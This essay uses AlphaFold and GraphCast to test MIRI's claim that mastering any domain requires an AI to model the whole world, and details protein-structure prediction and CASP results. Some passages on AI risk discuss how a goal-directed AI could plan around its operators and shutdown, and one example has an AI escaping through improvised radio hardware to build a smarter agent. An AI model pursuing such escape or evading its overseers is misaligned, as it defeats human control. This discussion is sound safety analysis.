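# Superhuman scientific prediction systems as counterexamples to whole-world modeling

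## The claim that mastering any real-world domain means modeling the whole world

A narrow prediction system is a machine-learning model that maps one fixed kind of input to one fixed kind of output. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. GraphCast, from the same company, forecasts the world's weather from the recent state of the atmosphere. Several such systems outperform human experts or the best earlier software, even though their inputs describe only a small part of the world.

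Superhuman scientific prediction systems are a test case in a dispute about the risks of advanced AI. Some writers argue that no system can keep getting better at a real-world domain without coming to model the wider world, including people and its own situation. If this whole-world claim is true, an AI that its developers meant only for medicine would eventually learn things they had hoped to keep from it, such as the fact that somebody can switch it off. Very capable specialists without such knowledge are at least conceivable if the claim is false.

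### Shadows of a larger world

The clearest statement of the claim comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superhuman AI for more than twenty years and now campaigns for an international halt to its development. In *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, from September 2025, MIRI imagines that the world has put all frontier AI work into a single international center with orders to stop at the first warning sign, and asks how the center could do the most good without endangering everyone. MIRI's answer is to shut the center down, but it does not call the project impossible, and it sketches how it would proceed if forced to try.

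In the sketch, a weak AI rewrites the purely medical content of medical papers in a special-purpose language. Developers then train a fresh AI on the rewritten facts alone, so that it learns medicine without learning about human psychology, how to reprogram itself, or even that a larger world exists. The translation is needed because ordinary papers also mention the outside world, and their level of detail reveals facts about the people who wrote them. MIRI therefore would not train even a "biology-only" model directly on biology papers.

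MIRI writes that "the facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world," and infers that an AI cannot get arbitrarily better at reasoning about medicine without starting to reason about that larger world too. This assumes that some medical problems benefit from general intelligence, so training that keeps improving medical performance will eventually improve general intelligence as well. A separate worry is that an AI that grows large and smart enough, even on the filtered facts, would plausibly develop its own goals.

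MIRI does think, however, that a narrow medical AI could go further than a general one before anything alarming showed up. Perhaps the center would have cures for cancer and many disorders of aging before it saw the first warning sign of the kind that, in MIRI's view, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was already showing routinely in 2024. Everything an AI has to know is a "safety burden," but some subjects make an AI dangerous sooner than others. MIRI guesses that the worst include computer programming, AI research, human psychology, the prediction of individual people, game theory and decision theory. MIRI does not recommend such a project, since it says it could count on one or two hands the people it would trust to run one.

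A similar concession appeared earlier in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 *Time* op-ed in which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He wrote that if he had unlimited freedom to write laws, he might make a single exception for AIs trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and not to the level where they start talking or planning. He would drop the exception immediately if it complicated the ban.

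MIRI's note reports no experiment and, beyond the guess about cancer, does not say how good a medical AI could get before it had to model the larger world. It relies on a reasonable intuition about medicine. People fall ill because of what they eat, where they work and whom they sleep with, so an unboundedly good physician would have to know about all that. It is much less clear that predicting the shape of a protein requires such broad knowledge.

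### Ways to win a chess game

A related argument in the same literature holds that almost all real-world domains are "rich." A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, if its possibilities are too many and too irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and if people can't easily prove from its known mechanics that some event or goal is impossible. Abstract tic-tac-toe is among the least rich domains. Abstract chess is richer, and chess between real people in a real room is richer still.

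Someone who wants to win that real game can pick a move that this particular opponent is likely to misread. They can also annoy the opponent, offer candy, promise to lose the next few games, drug or shoot the opponent, switch the pieces when nobody is looking, bribe the referees, or tamper with the cameras so that the other player appears to be cheating. The most extreme example is an AI that makes badly designed circuits work as a radio, uses it to get onto the internet, and builds a smarter agent there. The conclusion is only that people should allow at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence will find strategies they could not have foreseen, unless its options are extremely restricted.

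Every item on the list is an action. A program that can only output legal chess moves cannot offer candy. The only item it can still use is a move that plays on the opponent's psychology, and a model of the opponent would help it choose one. A program that only predicts has even fewer options. Training compares a predicted protein shape with a measured one, which the prediction cannot change, and gives no credit for influencing anyone. Forecasts do change the world once people act on them, but a system benefits from that effect only if its training rewards it. So the rich-domains argument gives a good reason why an AI that pursues a result and has many ways to act would gain from knowing about everything in reach, but not why a predictor would.

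The libertarian magazine Reason makes a similar point against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI. Its article *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that they define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which combines understanding and acting in one concept and makes any sufficiently intelligent system a world-shaping agent by definition. This is a fair objection to the definition, but Soares also has a reason to expect the two abilities to arrive together that does not depend on definitions. In his October 2023 essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he expects dangerous AIs to do something akin to caring about outcomes, roughly because people are trying to build AIs that steer the future into a narrow band, such as one where a cancer cure is printed on a particular piece of paper. On this account, the danger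 arises because customers want outcomes such as cures, and pay for a protein's shape only as a means to them.

The closest formal result also concerns action. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers an agent that is given goals and acts in an environment where the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. It proves that if the agent's regret, meaning its shortfall from the best achievable performance, stays within a bound across a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, the agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of the environment. The proof shows how an observer can work out the environment's behavior by giving the agent a series of goals and watching which actions it chooses. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of their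 environment and act with some randomness. It also weakens the generality requirement by showing that goals made up of only two subgoals are enough.

These theorems support the whole-world claim less than their titles suggest. The "world" in them is whatever environment the theorist has specified, so an agent in a maze has to model only the maze. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly says that world models in general have to capture only the properties of the environment that matter for their purpose. The theorems also don't apply to a system with one fixed output and no goals to choose among.

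### Three strengths of the claim

Much of the quarrel over AlphaFold comes from people defending and attacking claims of different strength.

The mildest version of the claim is that wider knowledge helps, and hardly anyone denies it. An extra fact never makes an ideal predictor do worse on average.

The expert-level version of the claim is that a system needs wider knowledge to beat experts. One superhuman system without that knowledge is enough to refute it, at least for the task in question.

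The limit version, which appears in MIRI's note, says that improving "arbitrarily" requires a model of the larger world. No existing system has improved without end, so none can refute this version outright. But an individual system can show how far improvement went before wider knowledge became necessary, which is more useful to know. MIRI does not appear to hold the expert-level version, because a narrow AI that found cures for cancer would have outdone every living expert.

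The difference between beating experts and improving forever matters to anyone who hopes to confine a goal-directed AI. Such an AI can plan around its operators if it has a model of them, its own hardware and the possibility of shutdown, but not if it has no idea that it has operators. If this knowledge comes automatically with competence, withholding data from the system only delays it, and the question is for how long. Treaty drafters already have to guess the answer. The international agreement that MIRI proposes, as described in its *Summary* (2026), would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Yet it would permit narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery, and let the treaty's technical body authorize specialized training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes. Those exceptions make sense only if some useful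 systems stay narrow for as long as people keep improving them.

The simplest form of the counterexample is that AlphaFold and GraphCast excel at predicting parts of the real world, though neither receives any data about human minds or its own situation. Excelling in a real-world domain therefore does not require a model of the whole world. This argument is most open to attack over what counts as a "domain."

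### Domains, subtasks and what the input leaves out

A domain is a field of practical work that people judge by its results in the world, such as developing medicines or protecting people from storms. A subtask is one step of that work, with its own input, output and score. The finished output of a subtask is an artifact, such as a set of atomic coordinates or a forecast map. A system can excel at a subtask without much improving the domain's results. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* describes this gap in biology, where molecular problems are the most solvable for models such as AlphaFold but also the furthest from the diseases that AI companies hope to cure. Structural biologists had built up data that a model could learn from, but nobody has comparable data for curing cancer.

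"Superhuman" means better than the best human result on a stated measure, whether that result comes from a person or an institution such as a national weather service. Often a new model beats an older program, and calling it superhuman on that basis overstates the result unless the writer identifies the comparison.

How could a system become superhuman at a subtask while ignorant of nearly everything? The likeliest explanation is input sufficiency, the condition in which the input already holds nearly all the obtainable information about the target, so that facts about the rest of the world add little. Information theory gives this an exact form. Let Y be the target, X the input and W the rest of the world. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for an ideal predictor who knows X. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.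 The most that W can add is then

I(Y;W|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,W),

the uncertainty that remains given X alone, minus the uncertainty that remains given X and W together. The quantity is never negative, which is why the mildest version of the claim is so safe. It also never exceeds H(Y|X). W can therefore be nearly worthless for two quite different reasons: X may almost settle the matter, or X may leave a lot unsettled that is plain noise, which no other fact would remove either.

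Some invented numbers give a feel for the sizes. Let Y be whether it rains on a certain town tomorrow, and X a description of today's atmosphere. Suppose that X lets a forecaster name the likelier outcome every day and be right 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.469 bits. Now hand the forecaster W, with every fact about irrigation, factories, traffic and the mayor's opinions, and suppose that reliable accuracy goes up to 91%. Uncertainty falls to about 0.436 bits. All the rest of the world was worth 0.033 bits, some 7% of what was missing. (For the figures to be consistent, W has to reverse the forecast about one day in 82 and firm it up slightly on the others.)

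With the same X, we could instead predict whether the townspeople will leave their homes tomorrow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the atmosphere alone leaves this at even odds, or one bit of uncertainty, and that W raises accuracy to 90% because it covers evacuation orders, road conditions and how people remember the last false alarm. W is now worth about 0.531 bits, sixteen times as much as before. Forecasting the rain is a subtask. The domain also includes getting people out of the rain's way, which depends on much more of the world than the atmosphere.

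Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in his 2008 essay *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, years before AlphaFold existed. The essay accepts that every event is in some sense connected with its whole past, but says the list of noticeable connections is much shorter. A penny on Earth pulls on the Moon with an acceleration of around 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ meters per second squared, but no astronomer could tell from the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails, because quantum uncertainty and thermal noise swamp the effect. A good enough mind could infer the laws of physics from a beach pebble, and something about the mass of its planet, but not the planet's countries or politics. One commenter doubted that the pebble would reveal even the laws of physics, because electromagnetic forces so dominate gravity inside it that a nearly identical pebble might exist under a different law of gravity. In the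 notation above, I(Y;W|X) may be greater than zero for almost any pair of facts and still be too small for anyone to use. The limit version of the whole-world claim could then be true only because of differences too small for anyone ever to measure.

It can be hard, however, to keep one subject out of an AI's model of the world. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how one would build an AI that was very good at predicting everything except the contents of your basement. Most facts are linked to many others, so a naive design would probably end up with something that was technically not a model of the basement but did the same job. This is a serious difficulty for an AI that has to be accurate about everything else. For a system with a single target, the difficulty arises only with facts linked to that target, and Yudkowsky allows that a partial exclusion might be good enough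 for most practical purposes.

### Where the formula stops

The formula measures the information W adds about Y beyond what is in the input X. The AI in MIRI's note, however, infers the larger world from the medical facts themselves, which are part of the input. Anything computed from X adds zero bits by this measure, but computing it may still be the only practical way to get from X to Y. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune by working backward from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Neptune was already implicit in the record of Uranus's past positions, yet nobody could predict the next ones well without it. A narrow system might come to represent unseen parts of the world for the same reason, and a low value of I(Y;W|X) would not rule that out.

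What a prediction system could learn to represent depends on what produced its training data. Patients, doctors and companies shape the records of drug trials, whereas chemistry and evolution shape amino acid sequences. It is hard to see how a system trained only on those sequences could learn that off switches exist.

The formula also assumes a predictor that has already learned the right probabilities. Real systems have to learn the map from X to Y from examples, and when examples are scarce, general knowledge may help them find it. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses an artificial puzzle to show how strong such an effect can be. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the answer is whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. Each simple puzzle has four hidden positions, and the compound puzzle has sixteen, taken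 from four simple puzzles. None of the 40 networks trained on the compound puzzle alone had learned it after two billion examples. When the training also included the simple puzzles, 27 of 40 networks learned the compound one, typically within 200 million examples. They probably did so by solving the four simple puzzles in an early layer and combining the answers in a later one.

The string of digits in that experiment fully determines the answer, yet the narrowly trained networks still failed, so a sufficient input does not guarantee that narrow training will work. But the "broader" training consisted of smaller pieces of the same puzzle, not general knowledge of the world. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that narrow training does work in many domains, such as self-driving, where cars do not have to learn from a broad corpus of text. They also observed in 2025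 that the most competent AI in any given domain was, with some notable exceptions, a general system. The systems most often cited against the whole-world claim are among those exceptions.

- What goes in? The input fixes which parts of the world the system could infer at all.
- Who prepared the input? If people or physics-based software have already packed a great deal of knowledge into it, a wider model does exist, but outside the system.
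- What comes out, an artifact that somebody has to use or an action that takes effect by itself?
- Whom or what did the system beat, and on what measure?
- What work remains between the artifact and a result that anyone outside the field would notice, and how much does that work depend on knowing about people?

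## AlphaFold 2: predicting a protein's shape from its sequence

Proteins do most of the chemical work in a living cell. Each one is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds, and a gene specifies their order. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue, and a typical chain has a few hundred. The chain folds into a compact three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a public contest in 2020, uses the order of the residues to predict the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen.

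Such a prediction is possible because the sequence largely fixes the shape. Around 1960 the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen used chemicals to unravel ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 residues, and then removed the chemicals. The chains refolded in the test tube, without help from a cell, and worked again. Some proteins fold only with the help of a partner, and a few have more than one stable shape. For most small proteins, though, Anfinsen's result amounts to input sufficiency, meaning that an ideal physicist could work out the shape from almost nothing but the sequence.

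If each residue in a protein chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes two older approaches to finding the right one. Simulating the forces between atoms proved intractable even for moderate-sized proteins. Inferring the shape from evolutionary history worked better, but usually fell far short of experimental accuracy unless somebody had already solved the structure of a close relative. AlphaFold 2 also uses evolutionary data, and processes it with a neural network that has some physics and geometry built in.

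### Positions that change together

The clues come from a multiple sequence alignment, a table that lines up related proteins from many species so that corresponding residues share a column. The made-up example below has four relatives and five positions, and its letters are the standard abbreviations for amino acids.

| Species | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | K | L | G | E |
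| Second | S | K | V | G | E |
| Third | A | E | V | G | K |
| Fourth | S | E | L | G | K |

Position 4 never changes, which suggests that the protein needs a G there but doesn't show which positions are near it in the fold. Positions 2 and 5 always change together. K carries a positive charge and E a negative one, so the two attract. If they touch in the folded protein, a mutation from K to E at position 2 puts two negative charges side by side and weakens the fold, unless position 5 also changes from E to K. Over millions of years, the lineages that survive tend to be those with opposite charges at the two positions. Someone who knows no physics can still guess from the table that positions 2 and 5 are in contact.

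Mutual information measures the strength of the link. For two columns it is

I = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where p(a,b) is the share of species with letter a in one column and b in the other. Positions 2 and 5 show only two combinations, each in half the species, so I = 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. Positions 3 and 5 show all four possible combinations equally often, which gives zero.

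In real alignments, residues may vary together without touching. If residue 2 touches residue 5, and 5 touches 9, then 2 and 9 may also vary together. Two species may also share a pair of letters simply because they are closely related. Statisticians learned to correct for much of this. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reports that about 98% of the pairs with a genuine evolutionary link are close together in space.

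A protein's sequence already determines its structure, so the alignment adds almost no information for someone who can compute the physics. But a program that can't do that often needs the alignment to predict the structure successfully.

### From alignment to atoms

AlphaFold 2 begins by using standard programs to search billions of sequences for relatives of the target protein and align them. If experimenters have solved the structures of a few relatives, the system can also use their coordinates as templates.

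The network then works on two tables. One starts out as the alignment. The other, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues and comes to encode their relative positions. The network updates both tables in each of 48 successive blocks. For each pair of residues, a block combines their two alignment columns across all the species and adds the result to the pair's entry. A charge swap like the one above can count as evidence of contact at this step. The pair table in turn influences how the network next updates the alignment table.

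The entries must also be consistent. If residue A is 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a meter) from B, and B is 4 Å from C, then A and C are at most 9 Å apart. Jumper and colleagues arranged the calculations in triangles, so that the entries for A–B and B–C feed into the entry for A–C, and let the network learn how to use them.

The structure module then turns the pair table into coordinates. It treats each residue as a free-floating rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and turns them over several rounds. It can break the chain while doing this, so that each piece can move into place without moving the rest of the chain. Finally, a conventional physics program corrects impossible bond lengths and colliding atoms, though this doesn't make the structure more accurate on the usual scores.

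The system then runs again with its own output as input, a step its designers call recycling. To see how a prediction develops, the designers trained an extra structure module for each of the 48 blocks, which gave 192 intermediate structures over four passes. For LmrP, one of the 2020 contest proteins, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged whole segments many times and needed nearly its full depth.

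AlphaFold 2 also gives each residue a confidence score, which predicts how well the residue's local surroundings will match the experimental structure. Over 10,795 protein chains, the average score correlated with true accuracy at 0.76. The score is less good at distinguishing between models of similar accuracy. Users typically generate five models and keep the one with the highest confidence. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, found that AlphaFold 2 picked the most accurate of the five at most 35% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. Most of the mistakes were small, with an average loss in accuracy of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

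Jumper and colleagues trained the network on data up to April 2018 from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined structures. The network predicted a structure, compared its atom positions with the measured ones, and adjusted its parameters to reduce the error. It also had to fill in hidden or altered letters in the alignment, which taught it to use links between positions without being given a formula such as mutual information. The researchers then had a trained network predict structures for about 356,000 sequences with no known structure, and trained a new network on a mixture of its confident predictions and the experimental structures. The main run took about eleven days on 128 specialized processor cores.

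### The blind test of 2020

Since 1994, structural biologists have compared prediction methods every two years in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Experimenters who are about to solve a protein's structure share its sequence before the structure is public, so research groups can't tune their methods to the answer. The groups submit their models, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental result (CASP, 2026).

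AlphaFold 2 entered the fourteenth round, CASP14, which ran from May to July 2020 and drew 146 entries. On 87 separately assessed protein units, its median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. When the side chains, which stick out from the backbone, were included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of residues. This is a common precaution against flaws in the experimental structures, but it can also hide real mistakes in the predictions. In CASP's own ranking, which adds up scores over all the targets, the runner-up was David Baker's group at the University of Washington. A review, *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, gives the totals as 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for Baker's group.

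AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 chains that entered the Protein Data Bank after the training cutoff and had no close match in the training data. The median error over whole chains was 1.46 Å.

In CASP14, AlphaFold 2 competed against automatic servers and expert groups, who may adjust their models by hand. It was superhuman in the sense that it beat the best human specialists at predicting structures, even with the software they used. It could not have beaten the laboratories on this measure, because CASP treats the experimental structure as the truth.

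### Single proteins after 2020

The most recent round with a published assessment is CASP16, from 2024. In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged predictions for 74 units of single protein chains in the main phase. At least one group got the overall fold right for every unit, and Yuan and colleagues call the problem nearly solved. Progress since the 2022 round was slight. Most groups built on AlphaFold 2 or its successor AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how other molecules bind. They improved on the standard programs by finding more related sequences for the alignment or by trimming floppy ends off the sequence.

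In the remaining failures, predicted helices came out long and straight where the real ones were slightly bent, and flexible loops came out as orderly helices. Parts of a chain that take their shape from a neighboring protein were often wrong if the model of the neighbor was wrong. Some of the worst-matching targets had experimental structures with physically implausible geometry, so a few disagreements may be due to experimental error.

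CASP has since moved on to harder targets. In its call for targets for the 2026 round, CASP17, it told experimenters that a protein AlphaFold 3 can model well is probably not worth submitting, and asked instead for immune complexes, membrane proteins, very large assemblies and proteins with few known relatives. The results were due at a conference in Rome at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) write in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in single-protein prediction. The team's system runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among their models.

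In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, as Randolph recounts in the Scientific American article *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. John Moult, the computational biologist who co-founded CASP, had said in 2020 that AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction. He told Randolph that the breakup did not surprise him, but that many related problems remain, including proteins that switch among several shapes.

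### Physics or memory

What AlphaFold 2 had to learn to predict protein shapes this well matters for the whole-world claim. It may have learned the physics of folding, in which case this narrow tool might contain a very general model of matter. Or it may match new sequences to structures in its training data.

James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov made the best-known case that AlphaFold 2 learned some physics in a 2022 paper, *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*. They proposed that the network has learned an approximate energy function, a rule that scores how stable an arrangement of atoms would be, and needs the alignment of evolutionarily related sequences only to find a good arrangement among the vast number of bad ones. To test this, they gave AlphaFold 2 a protein's sequence and candidate structures, ranging from nearly right to badly wrong, without the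 alignment. They then ranked the candidates by the network's confidence in its output, and the ranking was as good as that of the best methods of the time.

Some of the original results fit this account. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy falls steeply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, but improves little beyond about 100. They suggested that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape early on, but relies on it much less when refining that shape. Yuan and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2 and 3 can predict a small fraction of natural proteins well with no alignment at all, and take this as a sign that the systems learned physicochemical rules.

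But a network could also score candidate structures accurately by having learned what solved structures usually look like. To tell whether it relies on physics or on resemblance to solved structures, researchers need proteins for which the two lead to different answers.

Fold-switching proteins, which may make up 4–5% of all proteins, are one such group. They change from one fold to a very different one in response to their surroundings. For example, one end of the bacterial protein RfaH is a bundle of helices until the protein binds a particular stretch of DNA and the enzyme that reads it, and then the same residues rearrange into flat sheets. Lee and Porter describe a benchmark in which several AlphaFold-based methods generated around 300,000 structures for 92 fold switchers. Both shapes of each protein had been available in training, yet the methods found the less common one for only 35%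 of the proteins. Among seven proteins whose less common shape had not been in the training data, they found it for one.

Lee and Porter conclude that the successes come from memory. AlphaFold 2 produced several of the alternative shapes from a single sequence, with no alignment and in one pass, before it could have refined anything. Yuan and colleagues treat predictions without an alignment as evidence that the model learned physics, so both sides cite the same kind of result. Accuracy without an alignment rules out dependence on the evolutionary record, but it can't by itself show whether the model used physical knowledge or recall.

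Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues have defended a different explanation. They sorted the relatives of RfaH and of another fold switcher, Mad2, into 345 clusters of similar sequences and gave AlphaFold 2 one cluster at a time. Twelve clusters yielded an experimentally observed shape at least half the time, but did so less often after the researchers scrambled the links between positions, which suggests the network was using those links. Lee and Porter gave the same twelve clusters to CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that Bryant and Noé had retrained on data without alternative shapes. None of its 1,200 predictions matched an experimental structure.

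This is good evidence that AlphaFold 2 needs to have seen a switched fold before it can predict one, but weaker evidence about ordinary proteins. CFold predicted 57% of the alternative shapes in its own test, mostly small or moderate rearrangements, without having seen them in training. AlphaFold 2 also did well in 2020 on proteins with no known structural relative, which simple lookup cannot explain.

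Feldman and colleagues used another method to test whether predictions reflect physics or familiarity with known proteins. They deliberately damaged proteins and checked whether the predictions changed. They mainly tested AlphaFold 3, using 200 proteins whose structures appeared after its training cutoff. Half were single chains and half were complexes, and half of each group had relatives in the training data. The researchers replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the residues with the most harmful substitutes, such as a large water-loving residue in place of a small oily one, and concentrated the damage near the middle of the chain. They compared each new prediction with the one for the intact protein using the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 usually means that the two structures have the same fold.

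With 40% of the residues replaced, the predictions for single chains still had the same fold on average. Deleting a tenth of the residues also left most of the predicted folds intact. Predictions for fifteen fold-switching proteins hardly changed, even when the mutations targeted the regions known to trigger the switch. AlphaFold 3's average confidence score at 20% mutation was 0.62, just above the usual threshold for high confidence. Real proteins with so much damage to their cores would very probably not fold that way, though nobody made the mutants in a laboratory to check.

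Memorization is only one explanation for these results. In the main mutation experiment, Feldman and colleagues changed the target sequence but not its alignment, so most of the input still described the unmutated protein. When they built new alignments for the mutated sequences, the predictions changed even less, because a database search with a sequence that keeps 60% of its residues will often still find the original protein's relatives. The rival system ESMFold, which uses no alignment, lost the original fold much sooner, between 20% and 40% mutation. All this fits a system that relies more on the alignment than on the individual sequence. Proteins with and without relatives in the training data also behaved alike, which is evidence against the idea that AlphaFold 3 had memorized particular sequences. However, its confidence in single chains rose with the structural similarity of the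 best match in the older archive (a correlation of 0.39) and was almost unrelated to sequence similarity.

Predictions for a target in CASP16 showed the same weakness when compared with a real experiment. The experimenters had cut a stretch out of a long protein from a bird virus, and the cut apparently made one segment fold back and join a sheet. Most groups' models still showed that segment as an extended helix, which is probably its shape in the uncut protein. Only a few groups predicted the right shape, and one of the most successful did so by generating a very large number of candidates.

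Most likely, AlphaFold 2 learned a good deal about how natural proteins pack together, uses the alignment to find roughly the right structure, and falls back on familiar structures when that knowledge and the alignment are not enough. It outperformed every expert group without fully modeling the physics of folding, let alone the wider world.

### Where the wider world comes in

AlphaFold 2 still depends on a great deal of information about the world, but people and processes outside the system had already condensed that information into its inputs.

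Each row of the alignment is a version of the protein that worked well enough for the organism to survive, so the alignment summarizes an enormous number of natural experiments over the course of evolution. One of the databases that Jumper and colleagues assembled holds 2.2 billion sequences, including many from soil and seawater. Removing either this database or a second database of environmental samples lowered accuracy by less than one point on CASP's 100-point scale. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, and by more than 20 for a few proteins.

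The Protein Data Bank holds protein structures that researchers determined by experiment. At the time of the 2021 paper, it covered about 100,000 different proteins, each of which had taken months or years to solve. At an average of six months each, that is 50,000 years of laboratory work. Even so, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiments covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023), an essay on the award of a Lasker prize for AlphaFold, stresses that the system relied on decades of structural biology.

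AlphaFold 2's designers built its architecture around the facts that distances must obey the triangle inequality, that a residue's backbone is nearly rigid, and that a protein remains the same when rotated. A network without this built-in knowledge would have had to learn it from a fairly small set of examples.

AlphaFold 2 infers some things that its input leaves out. It can predict the structures of proteins that fold only around a heme group, the iron-bearing molecule that gives blood its color, without being given the heme. In one CASP14 target, it correctly arranged the side chains around a zinc ion that it cannot represent in its output. This resembles what MIRI means by facts that are shadows of a larger world. But the missing objects are within a few ångströms of the atoms it has to place, and there is no sign that the inference extends any further.

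The training data also reflects the people who collected it. Jumper and colleagues note that the network learns to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which is not quite the same as the structure in a living cell. Rigid, orderly proteins are easier for experimenters to work with, so the archive favors them, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that this bias is why predicted helices are too straight. A network can learn the bias without modeling the crystallographers whose work produced it.

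There is also a formal reason why knowledge about people adds so little here. Human affairs influence which proteins exist. Vaccination, for instance, changes which variants of a virus spread. But human affairs affect a protein's shape through its sequence, so once a predictor has the sequence, knowing the history of the vaccination campaign adds almost no information about the shape. I(Y;W|X) therefore stays close to zero, even though W and Y are related.

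People can improve on AlphaFold's predictions by using wider knowledge of biology, such as what a protein is for. In CASP16, the group MULTICOM had to model a long fiber from the tail of a virus that infects bacteria. AlphaFold 3 tended to predict a bent shape. The group knew that such fibers are normally straight, so it predicted the protein in three overlapping pieces and joined them, with a much better result.

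General AI systems know far more about the world than AlphaFold does, so their scores at predicting protein structures are a rough test of how much that knowledge helps. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) gave CASP16 targets to twelve coding agents, which are language models that write and run their own programs, and barred them from using other neural networks. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 out of 100 on CASP's accuracy scale when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. With the databases, the agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins with a closely related known structure, but scored less than half as much on proteins with none. Specialized systems still lead, but their lead has narrowed quickly. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang cites another recent benchmark in which general models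 beat the best automatic methods of the early CASP rounds, and attributes their skill to memory of biological training data. In these tests, broad knowledge was a poor substitute for the right data about proteins.

### An easy subset of proteins

A skeptic might still say that AlphaFold 2 succeeded because evolution had made the problem easy. Most random chains of amino acids have no single stable shape. Too many proteins that clump or fold differently each time would harm a cell, so selection favors sequences that fold quickly and reliably. AlphaFold 2 didn't have to solve the general problem, which is much harder. Computer scientists proved in the late 1990s that finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard in simplified models that place the chain on a grid, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

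The pattern of failures supports this view. Accuracy drops for proteins with few relatives, including many from viruses, and for sequences that evolution never produced, such as the mutants that Feldman and colleagues invented. They point out that the training data consist almost entirely of stable natural proteins, so a network has little chance to learn what makes a protein unstable.

Natural proteins are "easy" only in a relative sense. Specialists tried for half a century to predict their shapes without solving the problem, and these are the proteins biologists most often want to know about. The objection does limit the lesson for other fields, since few problems come with billions of variations that natural selection has already tested. It also doesn't refute the version of the whole-world claim that concerns prediction in the limit.

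It does not help that version much, though. To predict the mutants and the fold switchers, a system would need more chemical information than AlphaFold 2's input contains: the energies of competing shapes, the temperature and acidity of the solution, and the molecules nearby.

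## AlphaFold 3 and similar models: predicting how molecules bind

Most drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a protein, often in a pocket that normally holds one of the body's own molecules. The attached molecule is called a ligand, and its pose is its position and orientation on the protein. A co-folding model predicts the protein's shape and the ligand's pose together. Its inputs are the protein's sequence and alignment, and a line of text that lists the ligand's atoms and bonds.

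Predicting how a protein binds a small molecule, or ligand, is harder than predicting the protein's structure alone. Evolution has left billions of protein sequences to compare, but a molecule invented by a chemist has no evolutionary relatives. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) points out that co-folding models have no comparable outside record of how ligands bind. They have to learn this from solved structures, and most drug-like molecules appear in very few of those. The protein may also change shape to fit the ligand.

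Researchers usually count a pose as correct if its root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) from the experimental pose is below 2 Å. For a ligand of N atoms,

RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N],

where each d is the distance between an atom's predicted and measured positions once the two proteins are lined up. A ligand with every atom 1 Å out of place passes. One with a quarter of its atoms 5 Å out and the rest perfect fails, at 2.5 Å.

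### From random coordinates to a structure

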